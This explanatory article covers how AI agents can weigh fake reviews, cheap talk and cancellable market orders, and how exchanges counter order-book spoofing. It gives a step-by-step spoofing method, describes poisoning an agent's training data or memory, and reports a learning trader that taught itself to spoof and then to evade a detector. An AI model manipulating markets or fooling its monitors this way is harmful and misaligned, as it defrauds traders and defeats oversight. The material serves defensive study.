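# How AI agents should weigh cheap, retractable signals when forming beliefs

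## When a signal that costs nothing still carries information

An AI agent is a computer program that takes in information, estimates how things stand and acts on that estimate, for instance by buying a product, placing a trade or writing up the results of a search. Much of the information comes from other parties who chose to send it: reviews from buyers, votes in a ranking, forum posts, the orders that traders display in a market, reports from other agents. Most of these signals cost almost nothing to produce, and the sender can often retract them, so anyone who would gain from misleading an agent can fake them in large numbers. An agent that ignored all cheap signals would be safe from these fakes, but it would also lose useful information, because most people who review a kettle have no reason to lie about it. Statisticians and economists studied how much weight to give such signals long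 before AI agents existed, and their results apply to agents with few changes.

A *signal* here means anything an agent observes that another party chose to send or display, such as a five-star rating. A signal is *cheap* if it costs the sender almost nothing whether it is true or false. A forum post praising software, for example, takes a minute to write either way. A signal is *retractable* if the sender can cancel or delete it before it binds them, as a trader can cancel an offer to buy shares before anyone accepts it. An offer placed to mislead, and meant to be cancelled, is a spoof order. *Commitment* is what the sender stands to lose if the signal is false or if someone acts on it. A seller who leaves a $100 deposit for buyers to claim if the goods are faulty has committed $100. Signals are often both cheap and retractable, but a signal can have one property without the other. A trader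 pays nothing to display an offer, but has to buy if somebody accepts it before it is cancelled.

A *sybil* is one of several identities that a single party uses to pose as many parties, such as one of fifty buyer accounts that all belong to the seller. The term comes from work on computer networks that protect themselves by consulting several machines instead of one. In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur pointed out that this protection fails if one hostile machine can present itself as many. He showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible except under assumptions he calls extreme and unrealistic.

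### The weight of a signal

Suppose an agent wants to know whether a claim is true. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, meaning the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that a probability of 75% is odds of 3 to 1. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then takes a simple form:

odds after the signal = odds before the signal × (probability of the signal if the claim is true ÷ probability of the signal if the claim is false)

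The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) describes it as the degree to which a hypothesis "surpasses its negation as a predictor of the data". A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves them unchanged. For a positive result on a medical test, the ratio is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, so a test that flags 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy has a ratio of 9. If one person in a hundred has the disease, a positive result moves the odds from 1 to 99 up to 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%.

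The formula doesn't include the signal's cost, so a free signal with a likelihood ratio of 10 deserves more weight than an expensive one with a ratio of 2. Cost matters only insofar as it affects how often people send the signal when the claim is false.

If good products get positive reviews 80% of the time and bad ones 40% of the time, a positive review has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.4 = 2, and a negative one has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.6 = 1/3. An agent that starts at even odds that a product is good should move to 2 to 1, or about 67%, after reading one positive review.

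If half of all reviews, for good and bad products alike, are fake and positive, a good product gets a positive review with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. The ratio for a positive review falls to 0.9/0.7, about 1.29. Negative reviews become rarer, but all of them are genuine, and their ratio is still 0.1/0.3 = 1/3. In a third market, only the bad sellers buy fakes, which make up 80% of their reviews. A bad product then gets a positive review with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.88, compared with 0.8 for a good one, so a positive review is slight evidence that the product is bad.

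| Market | Positive if good | Positive if bad | Ratio of a positive review | Ratio of a negative review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fakes | 80% | 40% | 2 | 0.33 |
| Half of all reviews fake | 90% | 70% | 1.29 | 0.33 |
| Fakes are 80% of bad sellers' reviews | 80% | 88% | 0.91 | 1.67 |

The last cell is correct, although it looks odd, because in that market a complaint is a sign that real customers wrote the reviews. Who fakes reviews matters more than how many are fake. Fakes spread evenly over good and bad products weaken a positive review as evidence of quality, but they never make it evidence that the product is bad, whatever their share. If only bad sellers buy fakes, a positive review can become evidence that the product is bad. In this example, that happens once fakes make up more than two thirds of the bad sellers' reviews.

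Small errors in each review's likelihood ratio compound when an agent multiplies the ratios from many reviews. Suppose a product has eight positive reviews and two negative ones. An agent that believes there are no fakes computes 2⁸ × (1/3)², or about 28 to 1 in the product's favour. If half the reviews are fake, the right figure is about 0.83, which is mild evidence against the product. The multiplication also assumes that the reviews are independent given the product's quality, and sybils violate that assumption. Fifty reviews from one seller's fifty accounts reflect a single decision to buy praise, so an agent should give all fifty together the weight of that one decision.

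An agent can also discount reviews too heavily. If it assumes that half are fake when none are, it needs nearly three positive reviews to change its belief as much as one should have. It usually cannot tell from the reviews alone what share are fake, so it has to reason about who would want to send them, which is a question for game theory.

### Cheap talk

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes cheap talk as costless, nonbinding, unverifiable messages that may still affect what the listener believes. In its running example, a company, Rayco, must give a new employee, Sally, either a demanding job or an undemanding one. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, but Rayco considers the two equally likely. Rayco wants her in the demanding job if her ability is high and in the undemanding one if it is low.

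In the first version, Sally also wants the job that suits her ability, because the demanding job would overwhelm her if her ability is low and the easy one would bore her if it is high. She has no reason to lie, so Rayco can ask her. In the second version, the demanding job pays better and nobody monitors performance closely, so Sally wants it whatever her ability. She would claim high ability whether or not she has it, so the claim has a likelihood ratio of 1 and Rayco learns nothing from it.

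Talk can fail even in the friendly version. In game theory, an equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no party gains by changing its own strategy alone. Suppose Rayco ignores whatever Sally tells it. Then she may as well talk at random, and if she talks at random, Rayco is right to ignore her. The same reasoning applies to every cheap-talk game, so every such game has this "babbling" equilibrium. Farrell and Rabin think it absurd to predict babbling between people who share a language and have no reason to deceive each other. They argue that people start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" But for a designer of AI agents, a babbling equilibrium is a real possibility. If every agent in a market ignores reviews, nobody has much reason to write careful ones, and ignoring them becomes correct.

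Most cases of interest lie between Sally's two. The sender's interests partly overlap with the receiver's, but the sender would like to exaggerate somewhat. Farrell and Rabin explain why the receiver can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount from every claim. If Sally wants Rayco to overestimate her ability by b, and she knows that Rayco subtracts c, she will overstate it by b + c. Any fixed discount fails in the same way if an adversary knows about it and can exaggerate further without penalty.

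Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, found that a sender can credibly convey only a range in which the truth lies, and that the ranges can be finer the closer the two parties' interests are. Their theorem stands, although Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the original proof and supplied a correct one.

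Wolitzky (2024) works through the simplest case in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course. Quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the receiver wants to estimate it as closely as possible, and the sender wants the estimate to be too high by b. At the boundary between two ranges, the sender must be indifferent between reporting the lower and the higher one, since otherwise senders close to the boundary would switch. This condition makes each range 4b wider than the one below it.

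With b = 0.1, the most informative equilibrium has two ranges, from 0 to 0.3 and from 0.3 to 1. The receiver estimates 0.15 after a report of "low" and 0.65 after a report of "high". A sender with a true quality of 0.2 would like an estimate of 0.3. She reports "low" because 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is. The coarse ranges keep her honest because they leave her no way to exaggerate slightly. If b shrinks to 0.05, a third range becomes possible. Once b reaches 0.25, only babbling is left. The ranges also widen towards the top, so claims in the direction the sender favours are vaguer, and the receiver learns more from a boastful sender's modest claim than from a high one.

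A sender who always wants the same outcome can still be informative, provided there is something the sender does not care about. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two products and wants to sell either one. "Buy something" carries no information, but "the first is better than the second" does, because the seller gains nothing by getting the order wrong. This comparison raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and also leaves the buyer better off. Wolitzky notes that it is less clear how robust such results are, because a slight private preference for one product could determine what the seller says, for example if a shop earns a higher margin on it.

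A receiver can also ask several senders. If two of them know the same fact and both would hate some response, the receiver can threaten that response whenever their reports differ, so that neither gains by lying alone. Wolitzky calls the assumption that such a response exists not necessarily realistic. A worse problem for an agent on the open internet is that the two senders may be sybils, accounts controlled by a single party that can make them agree on anything.

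All of this assumes that senders lie whenever they benefit from it. Farrell and Rabin remark that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should, which makes cheap signals from the general public more informative than the theory implies. This is little help where an adversary can add any number of accounts.

### Costly signals

If talk is too unreliable, a receiver can look for signals that cost something. In the classic account, Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), such a signal is informative only if it costs more for the people who would send it falsely.

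In Spence's example, each worker in one group produces 1 unit of value for an employer and each worker in a second group produces 2, but the employer cannot tell them apart before hiring. Education does not change what anyone produces. Acquiring y units of education costs a worker in the first group y and a worker in the second only y/2, perhaps because the second group finds studying easier. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units and 1 to everyone else.

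Reaching the threshold y* raises a worker's pay by 1. It costs the less productive workers y*, so they will not bother if y* is above 1. It costs the more productive workers only y*/2, so they will do it if y* is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the two groups perfectly, and the employer is right to believe that educated workers are more productive. If education cost both groups the same, either everyone would find it worthwhile or no one would. The signal would then be equally probable from both groups, so its ratio would be 1, however expensive it was. A $5 fee per review would likewise fail to separate honest buyers from fraudulent sellers if it deterred both equally. It might even do harm, because a seller with thousands of dollars at stake will pay it more readily than a customer with nothing to gain.

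A higher cost adds no information once the groups have separated. A threshold of 1.9 sorts Spence's workers no better than one of 1.1, and the productive workers bear the extra cost. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, derived the general conditions for honest signalling and found that the cost to an honest sender does not affect whether honesty is stable. That cost can be zero, or the signal can even benefit its sender. Stability depends on what would happen to a sender who departed from the honest signal. This contradicts the handicap principle, an influential theory that animal signals such as the peacock's tail are honest because they are wasteful. An agent can therefore learn from a commitment that costs honest senders nothing, such as a deposit that is returned to everyone who told the truth.

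*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats free talk and unforgeable proof as two ends of one scale. In the wide range between them, lying is possible but costs the liar something. Most signals that AI agents read fall somewhere on this scale, and technology can move them along it.

Tailored job applications lost their value as a signal within about a year. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers bid for short assignments with a brief written proposal. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job post, and click data to measure how long the worker had spent on it. Before language models came into wide use, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. Employers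 had good reason to pay for tailoring, because it reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would finish the job. After language models came into wide use, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring stopped predicting completion. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones came from workers who had spent less effort.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied what happened when some workers on the same site got an AI cover-letter tool. The correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%. The drop was immediate, and it was larger among experienced employers, who turned to workers' past job records instead.

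Galdin and Silbert isolated the effect of losing the signal by estimating a model of the market as it was before language models, then simulating it with proposals that carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often, partly because able workers tended to ask for higher pay and lost out once employers could compare only price. The simulation assumes a complete loss of the signal, and the real market may have lost less. Simulated employers came out very slightly ahead because lower wages made up for weaker hires, while workers bore the loss. The switch to job records may also help less than it seems to, because Galdin and Silbert estimate that everything employers could see about a worker apart from the proposal, including reputation, accounted for only about 3% of the variation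 in ability.

### Deceiving a decision and deceiving a learner

The employers on Freelancer.com had learned from experience what a tailored proposal was worth, and they had to learn it again. In Spence's model, employers likewise hire, see how the workers turn out, and revise what they believe about the signal. AI agents seldom write down their likelihood ratios as explicit numbers. They too mostly learn them from past data, which gives an adversary two different targets.

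An adversary can use fake reviews to attack either the agent's decision or its learning. To attack the decision, the adversary plants a few fakes on the page that an already trained agent is about to read. To attack the learning, it plants them in the data that teaches the agent how to weigh reviews. For example, an agent might learn from a file of past purchases with 500 reviews of products that turned out good, 400 of them positive, and 500 reviews of products that turned out bad, 200 of them positive. It would correctly learn that a positive review is twice as likely for a good product as for a bad one, a ratio of 2. If an adversary adds 500 fake negative reviews to the good half, the share of positive reviews there drops to 400 in 1,000, or 40%, the same as in the bad half. The agent then learns a ratio of 1 and will ignore genuine praise for good products, even on a site with no fake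 reviews.

The US standards agency NIST (2025) draws the same line in its classification of attacks on machine learning. It calls training-stage attacks "poisoning", in which the adversary inserts or alters some of the training data. Deployment-stage attacks include "evasion", where the adversary changes the trained model's inputs but not the model itself. The difference matters most when signals are retractable. Once a site deletes a fake review, the agent's next decision is sound again, but deleting invented records from the training file leaves the agent with the wrong ratio until its developers retrain it.

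Many current agents fall between the two cases, because their underlying model stays fixed but they keep a changing store of notes or documents from one session to the next. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps* (2026) quotes Franklin, one of the researchers, as warning that a handful of poisoned documents in such a store is enough to reliably skew an agent's answers to particular questions. A planted document affects one decision at a time, as a fake review does, but it can keep doing so long after the original has vanished from the web. Agents that keep training while they act, as some trading programs do, are vulnerable to both kinds of deception from the same signal.

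Three kinds of remedy recur in the cases that follow. A discounting rule gives a signal less weight than its face value, for instance by capping the combined weight of reviews from new accounts. Commitment weighting gives a signal more weight the more its sender would lose if it were false. Training exposes the agent to fakes so that it learns weights that account for them.

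## How cancelled orders mislead traders that learn from the order book

Orders on stock and futures exchanges are cheap, retractable signals by design. A trader who wants to buy for less than the current price posts a limit order, which is an offer to buy a stated number of shares at a stated price or less. Sellers post limit orders that state the lowest price they will accept. The order book is the exchange's public list of every order that has not yet traded. The highest price offered by a buyer is the best bid, and the lowest price accepted by a seller is the best ask. When another trader accepts a price on the other side, the trade happens immediately, and the exchange fills the best-priced order first. Traders can cancel an order any time before it is filled, usually for free.

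A cancellation alone is weak evidence of deceit, because traders cancel most of the orders they post and can have honest reasons for doing so. *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) cites a count for the Nasdaq exchange in which traders cancelled 95% of limit orders and the median order lasted less than a second. When good news about a company breaks, for example, anyone still offering its shares at the old price will lose money to a faster buyer, so sellers withdraw their orders and post new ones.

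Traders read the order book because it helps them predict what others will do next. García Arenas (2025), in *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*, measured this for six Nasdaq stocks in April 2023. When buyers at Apple's best bid wanted more than twice as many shares as sellers at its best ask were offering, somebody made an immediate purchase about every two seconds, compared with about every 17 seconds when sellers outweighed buyers by the same margin. A limit order to sell at the best ask had a 19% chance of trading within one second when the book leaned towards buyers, and a 10% chance when it leaned towards sellers. A seller therefore gains from a book that leans towards buyers, and can make it lean that way by posting buy orders.

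### One spoof, step by step

In an example from Wang and colleagues, sellers offer 47 shares at four prices from 101.03 up, and buyers bid for 32 shares at three prices from 101.01 down. Suppose a spoofer owns some shares and wants to sell them for more than 101.01.

1. The spoofer posts an order to buy 200 shares at 101.00, one tick (the smallest price step) below the best bid. The demand on display jumps from 32 shares to 232.
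2. Anyone who wants to sell at once trades with the honest bid at 101.01 first, so that bid shields the spoof order. Whenever the best bid changes, the spoofer cancels and reposts one tick below the new one.
3. Other traders take the 200 shares as a sign of strong demand and expect the price to rise. Some raise their bids, and others buy straight away at the best ask.
4. The spoofer sells its shares to one of these buyers and cancels the 200-share order.

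A spoofer can also do the reverse, placing fake sell orders to push the price down before buying. In a case the UK's Financial Conduct Authority described in 2013, a trader allegedly drove the price down to buy and then up to sell, all within 0.6 seconds.

The spoofer has nominally committed 20,200 to buy 200 shares at 101.00, but its real commitment is the amount it would lose if somebody sold it those shares, multiplied by the chance of that happening before it cancels. That chance is almost zero for an order that waits behind others and moves whenever they do.

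### A market that can run twice

Researchers can rarely tell from exchange records what a trader intended, and they can't tell what the price would have been without a given order. Wang and colleagues therefore simulated a market that they could run twice, once with a spoofer and once without. As far as they knew, nobody had modelled spoofing in a changing market this way before.

Traders buy and sell a single security for 10,000 time steps. Its underlying value starts at 100,000, and at every step it takes a random shock and drifts 5% of the way back towards 100,000. When the session ends, each unit is worth the final underlying value plus a private amount that differs from trader to trader and shrinks with each extra unit held. These private amounts give traders a reason to trade, because moving a unit to someone who values it more creates a gain. A trader's surplus is its total gain from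 trading under this valuation.

Each trader arrives about once every 200 steps and gets a noisy reading of the underlying value. It cancels its previous order and posts a new one for a single unit, to buy or to sell at random. Traders set their prices in one of two ways.

Zero-intelligence traders estimate the final value from their own readings, add their private amount and demand a random margin. Some versions also accept the best price on the other side if it gives them 80% of the margin they wanted. None of them use the rest of the book, so a spoof order behind the best bid can't mislead them directly.

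Heuristic-belief-learning traders, or learners for short, estimate from recent orders the chance that each price will trade. For a bid at price P, the formula is:

chance of trading = successes ÷ (successes + failures)

The successes are recent bids at P or lower that found a seller, plus recent sell orders at P or lower. The failures are recent bids at P or higher that found no seller. This assumes that a bid at P would have succeeded if a lower bid did, and failed if a higher bid did. "Recent" means within the last 2, 3, 5 or 8 trades, depending on the version. A bid counts as a full failure once it has waited 200 steps, and as a fraction of a failure before that. The learner then picks the price that maximises its gain from a trade multiplied by the estimated chance of trading.

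*The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traces the deception to how the learner counts failed bids. Suppose a learner values a unit at 110 and is choosing between bids of 99 and 101. It counts 8 successes and 2 failures for 99, which gives an 80% chance of trading, and 9 successes and 1 failure for 101, which gives 90%. Its expected gain is 11 × 0.8 = 8.8 at 99 and 9 × 0.9 = 8.1 at 101, so it bids 99. If a spoofer has placed a bid for 200 units at 100 that has waited for 100 steps, the learner counts it as 100 failures for every price up to 100. The estimated chance at 99 drops to 8/110, about 7%, and the expected gain to 0.8. The estimate for 101 stays the same, because a failed bid at 100 is no evidence that a higher bid would fail, so the learner now bids 101.

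The spoof order still affects this calculation after it is cancelled. The formula counts a cancelled bid as a failure, in proportion to how long it waited, until enough new trades have pushed it out of the learner's memory.

### The search for stable strategies

Wang and colleagues tested nine market environments, combining three sizes of shock to the underlying value with three levels of noise in the traders' readings. A typical reading is off by about 30 at the lowest noise level and by about 30,000 at the highest, where it is nearly useless. They ran each environment with 28 traders and again with 65.

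Real traders drop strategies that lose money, so fooling simulated traders who had no other strategy would prove little. The researchers therefore let the traders choose among seven zero-intelligence strategies and four learning ones, and looked for mixes of strategies that were in equilibrium. They began with markets in which everyone used the same strategy, checked whether a single trader could earn more with another, added any strategy that did better, and repeated. Each mix needed thousands of simulated sessions, so they limited the number of mixes by approximating the 28-trader market as a four-player game. When one trader tried a new strategy, the other 27 acted as three blocks of nine. An equilibrium found this way is provisional, because a trader might earn more with a strategy outside the eleven.

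Without a spoofer, some traders still learned from the order book in most environments. Learning was most common in markets with many traders, small shocks and noisy readings, where the book adds most to what a trader already knows. Everyone ignored the book only in markets with 28 traders, large shocks and low or medium noise. Markets with learners generally produced more total surplus than markets where the researchers ruled learning out, and their prices tracked the underlying value better. The exceptions were two of the noisiest environments with 65 traders.

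### Who lost and who gained

The researchers then added a spoofer to every equilibrium that contained learners. The spoofer kept a 200-unit bid one tick below the best bid from step 1,000 onwards. Without spoofing, the book held about 12 orders on each side with 28 traders and about 30 with 65, so the spoof order was much larger than the real demand. They assumed the spoofer reacted instantly, so nobody could sell to it. For each equilibrium they ran 20,000 pairs of sessions, identical except for the spoof order.

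| Average result | 28 traders | 65 traders |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible gains from trade | 18,389 | 43,526 |
| Change in learners' combined surplus | −184 | −238 |
| Change in zero-intelligence traders' combined surplus | +19 | +40 |
| Exploiter's profit without spoofing | 201.8 | 46.3 |
| Exploiter's profit with spoofing | 206.1 | 50.5 |

Prices rose in every environment. The zero-intelligence traders gained by selling to learners who overpaid, but they gained far less than the learners lost. The difference, 165 with 28 traders and 198 with 65, consists of gains from trade that were never realized, because learners misjudged which prices would trade and units ended up with traders who valued them less. Higher prices can't account for it because they only transfer money from buyers to sellers. The spoofer received none of it, since it made no trades in these sessions. The loss is about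 0.9% of the possible gains from trade in the smaller market and 0.5% in the larger one.

To measure how much a spoofer could earn, the researchers tested a simple exploiter. It bought one unit below the long-run average price, then either spoofed or just waited for 1,000 steps, and sold once somebody bid above the average. Most of its profit came from buying low and selling high, which required no deception. Spoofing added 4.3 to its profit with 28 traders and 4.2 with 65. The increase was statistically significant in every environment but small, ranging from 1.2 to 11.5.

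These small profits cannot be compared directly with the traders' losses, because the exploiter spoofed for 1,000 steps and the spoofer in the paired sessions spoofed for 9,000. Dividing the losses by nine corrects for this only roughly, since the damage was not spread evenly over the session, but the result is still four to five times the exploiter's gain. An exploiter that traded more than one unit would presumably have earned more.

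### How learners confirm each other's error

In markets where learners outnumbered zero-intelligence traders, the price rise tended to grow as the session went on. Suppose one learner raises its bid because of the spoof order. The next learner then has two pieces of evidence in its memory, the spoof order and the raised bid, and a third may also have a completed trade at the higher price. All this evidence stems from one fake order, so none of them has learned anything new about the underlying value. But the raised bids are genuine offers, since the learners have to pay if a seller accepts. A rule that weighted each order by its sender's commitment would therefore discount the spoof order but not the bids that resulted from it.

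Zero-intelligence traders limited the error because they kept pricing from their own readings, and the spoof had less effect where they were the majority. In most markets its effect also levelled off or faded late in the session, because by then every trader had accumulated more readings and relied on them more heavily.

### Why traders go on reading the book

Wang and colleagues then searched for equilibria again with the spoofer present from the start, so that traders could stop learning from the order book if doing so was no longer profitable. Fewer traders learned from the book, but in most environments some still did.

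If half of the 28 traders are learners, their combined loss of 184 is about 13 each, which is small in a market where the average trader could gain about 650. A learner that stops reading the order book avoids that loss but also gives up the information in honest orders. As learners switch to zero-intelligence trading, which ignores the book, the spoof moves prices less, so the remaining learners lose less and have less reason to switch. The market settles with some learners still in it, and the spoofer can still deceive them.

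Even with a spoofer, markets with traders that learned from the order book generally produced more total surplus than markets without them. These traders usually did worse by ignoring the book altogether than by believing it. They had few options in between. They could change the length of their memory, but they could not learn that a huge bid just behind the best one deserves less weight. Wang and colleagues later tested ways of hiding or ignoring such orders.

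### The same harm in a larger market

Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, simulated a stock market with 500 zero-intelligence traders, 500 traders that bought and sold whenever the price departed from their own valuation, and 10 fast traders that predicted prices from the balance of buy and sell orders. Over 1,160 simulated days, a spoofer either posted fake bids of various sizes at various distances from the best price or, for comparison, behaved honestly. Spoofing cost the ten fast traders money, and their losses grew with the size of the fake orders, up to a limit, while the other thousand traders gained.

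Judging by Byrd's table of average profits, the spoofer gained very little of the money that the book readers lost. It made about $89,000 a day, while the ten book readers together lost about $2.4 million. Nearly all the rest went to the thousand traders that ignored the book. Byrd suggests that these traders gained because the book readers had been exploiting them and no longer could. That may be part of it, but in later runs with an honest trader in the spoofer's place, nine of the ten book readers still lost about $1,650 a day each on average. It is more likely that the other traders gained by taking the opposite side of the misled traders' bad trades, which fits the 2021 simulation.

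### Size, distance and the orders nearby

The spoof order in the 2021 study raised prices more in the market with 28 traders than in the one with 65. Gu and colleagues examined this more closely by adding a market maker, a trader that continually offers both to buy and to sell. They set up nine versions of the market that differed in liquidity, the ease of trading without moving the price. In the most liquid version, the market maker's orders were tightly packed around the underlying value. In the least liquid, its orders started far from that value and had wide gaps between them. Every version had 12 learners and 12 zero-intelligence traders. None of them could change strategy, so the results show the immediate damage, not what would remain after traders adapted.

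The spoofer posted the usual 200-unit bid and an order to sell one unit. Its best selling price, found by trial, was 10 ticks above the underlying value in the most liquid market and 140 ticks above it in the least liquid. Spoofing earned much less and did less harm in liquid markets. One reason is that the learners' formula counts the market maker's sell orders as successes, which offset some of the failures that the spoof order adds. The market maker also undercuts the spoofer, because buyers take the lowest ask first.

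A spoofer that could update its orders about every 50 steps earned 13% to 35% more than one that could update them only about every 170 steps, partly because the slower spoofer more often had to buy the units it had pretended to want. An order is less of a commitment when its sender can cancel it quickly. Two identical orders can therefore carry very different risks for their senders, and other traders can't see that difference in the order book.

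Evidence from real exchanges is more mixed about which markets spoofers prefer. García Arenas cites a Korean study in which they preferred smaller, more volatile companies, and a Taiwanese study in which they preferred heavily traded, volatile markets. Liquidity may reduce the profit from each spoof without making a market safe from spoofing.

These simulations date from 2021 to 2024, and their traders react to orders according to rules the researchers wrote. Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, studied real orders for bitcoin and ether on Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. They trained a small neural network to predict the next price movement from the size of new orders and their distance from the best price. The orders that shifted the prediction most were worth about $50,000 or more and were within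 a few basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the best price. With bitcoin at $100,000, three basis points are $30.

In Byrd's simulation, an order's distance from the best price made no difference within the range he tested, but real traders seem to give distant orders less weight. A spoofer therefore has to post closer to the best price and accept more risk of having to trade. Fabre and Challet found that suspicious orders were almost never at the best price, where that risk is highest.

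They also calculated that 31% of large orders could have spoofed the market, meaning that the orders were big enough and close enough to move the price to a spoofer's advantage. This is not an estimate of how many did, because it includes orders regardless of what their senders intended.

### Algorithms that learn to spoof

Byrd also replaced his hand-written spoofer with a program that learned by trial and error, with profit as its only goal. It could buy, sell, post bids slightly below the market and cancel them. It learned to spoof without being told to, and earned between about $24,000 and $121,000 a day depending on the size of its orders, compared with about $500 for an honest strategy. It also had rare but catastrophic losses, probably on days when somebody filled its fake orders. Byrd then trained the program with a spoofing detector that reduced its reward for suspicious sequences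 of orders or made it less likely to choose them. The detector's score fell from 0.76 to below 0.1, and profit fell by about two thirds. But most of the book readers still lost about $85,000 a day each on average, some fifty times what they lost alongside an honest trader. The program had learned to avoid what the detector recognised, but it may still have been misleading other traders.

*Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, 2024) shows mathematically that the most profitable trading strategy can include manipulation. This happens at some levels of risk tolerance when sell orders fill more easily than buy orders in a book that leans towards buyers, and buy orders fill more easily in a book that leans towards sellers. The paper's Nasdaq data fit this pattern. An algorithm that finds the best strategy under these conditions will therefore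 manipulate the market, even if each action available to it is innocent on its own. When two such algorithms kept learning while trading in the same market, they came to exploit each other's fake orders instead of neutralising their effect.

### The law

The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 outlawed spoofing (posting an order with the intent to cancel it before it trades) in US commodities markets, including futures. For shares, prosecutors rely on more general laws against fraud and manipulation. A jury first convicted someone of spoofing in 2015. Prosecutors accused the trader, Michael Coscia, of making almost $1.4 million in less than three months, according to IR Impact's *First HFT conviction for spoofing* (2015).

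In June 2026 the hedge fund founder Mingran Wang pleaded guilty to a scheme involving more than 3,000 spoofs (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026). According to the SEC (2026), the US securities regulator, between October 2021 and November 2024 he manipulated more than 150 thinly traded American Depositary Receipts, certificates that represent shares in foreign companies. He made more than $1.3 million, roughly $430 per spoof, and agreed to forfeit the money. He faces up to five years in prison (Appel, 2026).

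Punishment can make a fake order cost more than an honest one, which is Spence's condition for an informative signal. In Cartea's (2020) model, a trader who weighs the gain from spoofing against the expected fine spoofs less as that fine rises, and stops if it is high enough. But the expected fine depends on the chance of getting caught, and Wang's scheme ran for three years. Spoofing is difficult to prove because the offence lies in the intent, and an honest cancellation looks the same in the order book. Intent is even harder to establish for a program that taught itself to spoof. Under US guidance, the commodities rule does not cover trading that is merely reckless, and Byrd concludes that a firm whose algorithm learned to spoof by accident may not be breaking that rule.

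## Hiding, ignoring or limiting orders that can be cancelled

An exchange can try to catch spoofers, or it can make fake orders less useful without identifying them. Wang and colleagues chose the second approach because they thought spoofing couldn't be detected reliably. Honest traders also cancel most of their orders, so a cancellation is weak evidence of spoofing. There are too few confirmed cases to train a detector well, and spoofers can change their methods once they know how it works. *Detecting Multilevel Manipulation from Limit Order Book via Cascaded Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) reports that spoofers often spread their orders over several prices within milliseconds, so a detector has to examine groups of orders as well as single ones.

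*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) measured missed manipulation and false alarms in a simulated order book built to test controls on AI trading agents. Its hand-written rules flagged none of 500 sessions by honest trading programs, but a computer search found manipulative order patterns that the rules missed in all 2,400 test sessions. A statistical detector trained on similar patterns caught all 2,400, but it also flagged 15 of 100 sessions by a large, honest market maker. An alert is therefore about 6.7 times as likely in a manipulative session as in a session by such a market maker (a likelihood ratio of 1/0.15). If 1% of sessions are manipulative and the rest come from such market makers, an alert raises the probability of manipulation from 1% to only about 6%. The detector would probably do worse against patterns unlike those it was trained on.

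### Hiding the best prices

In *A Cloaking Mechanism to Mitigate Market Manipulation*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Wellman (2018) proposed cloaking, in which an exchange hides the K best prices on each side of the order book and publishes the rest, along with every completed trade. In the earlier example, honest buyers bid 101.01, 100.99 and 100.98, and sellers ask 101.03, 101.04 and higher. With K = 1, traders see only the bids from 100.99 down and the asks from 101.04 up.

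A spoofer wants to post just behind an honest bid that will trade first, but cloaking hides the best bid. The spoofer can safely post only behind a bid it can see, which in this example means 100.98 instead of 101.00. Fake orders that far from the best price mislead learners less. If the spoofer posts higher anyway, its order may turn out to be the best bid, and it may have to buy. Cloaking thus makes any fake order close to the market price more of a commitment to buy. The drawback is that learners see honest orders at the hidden prices late or never.

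The researchers weighed the benefit against the drawback by simulating 64 traders, who could choose whether to learn from the order book, and one exploiter like the one described earlier. The table shows the traders' combined surplus in equilibrium, from the detailed results Wang and colleagues published in 2021. A range means the researchers found several equilibria.

| Market | Spoofing ruled out, nothing hidden | Spoofing possible, nothing hidden | One level hidden | Two levels hidden | Four levels hidden |
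|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small shocks, noisy readings | 42,225 | 41,793 | 41,948 | 41,894 | 41,664–41,672 |
| Medium shocks, medium noise | 42,089 | 41,753–41,777 | 41,890–42,033 | 41,823 | 38,917–41,769 |
| Large shocks, precise readings | 41,700–41,869 | 41,710 | 41,192–41,593 | 41,211 | about 39,680 |

In the market with small shocks, spoofing cost the traders 432 when the whole order book was visible. Hiding one level of the book stopped the exploiter from spoofing and recovered about a third of that loss, though this improvement is only slightly larger than chance could explain. In the market with medium shocks, hiding one level recovered between a third and four fifths of the loss, but the exploiter still spoofed 71% of the time in one of the four equilibria.

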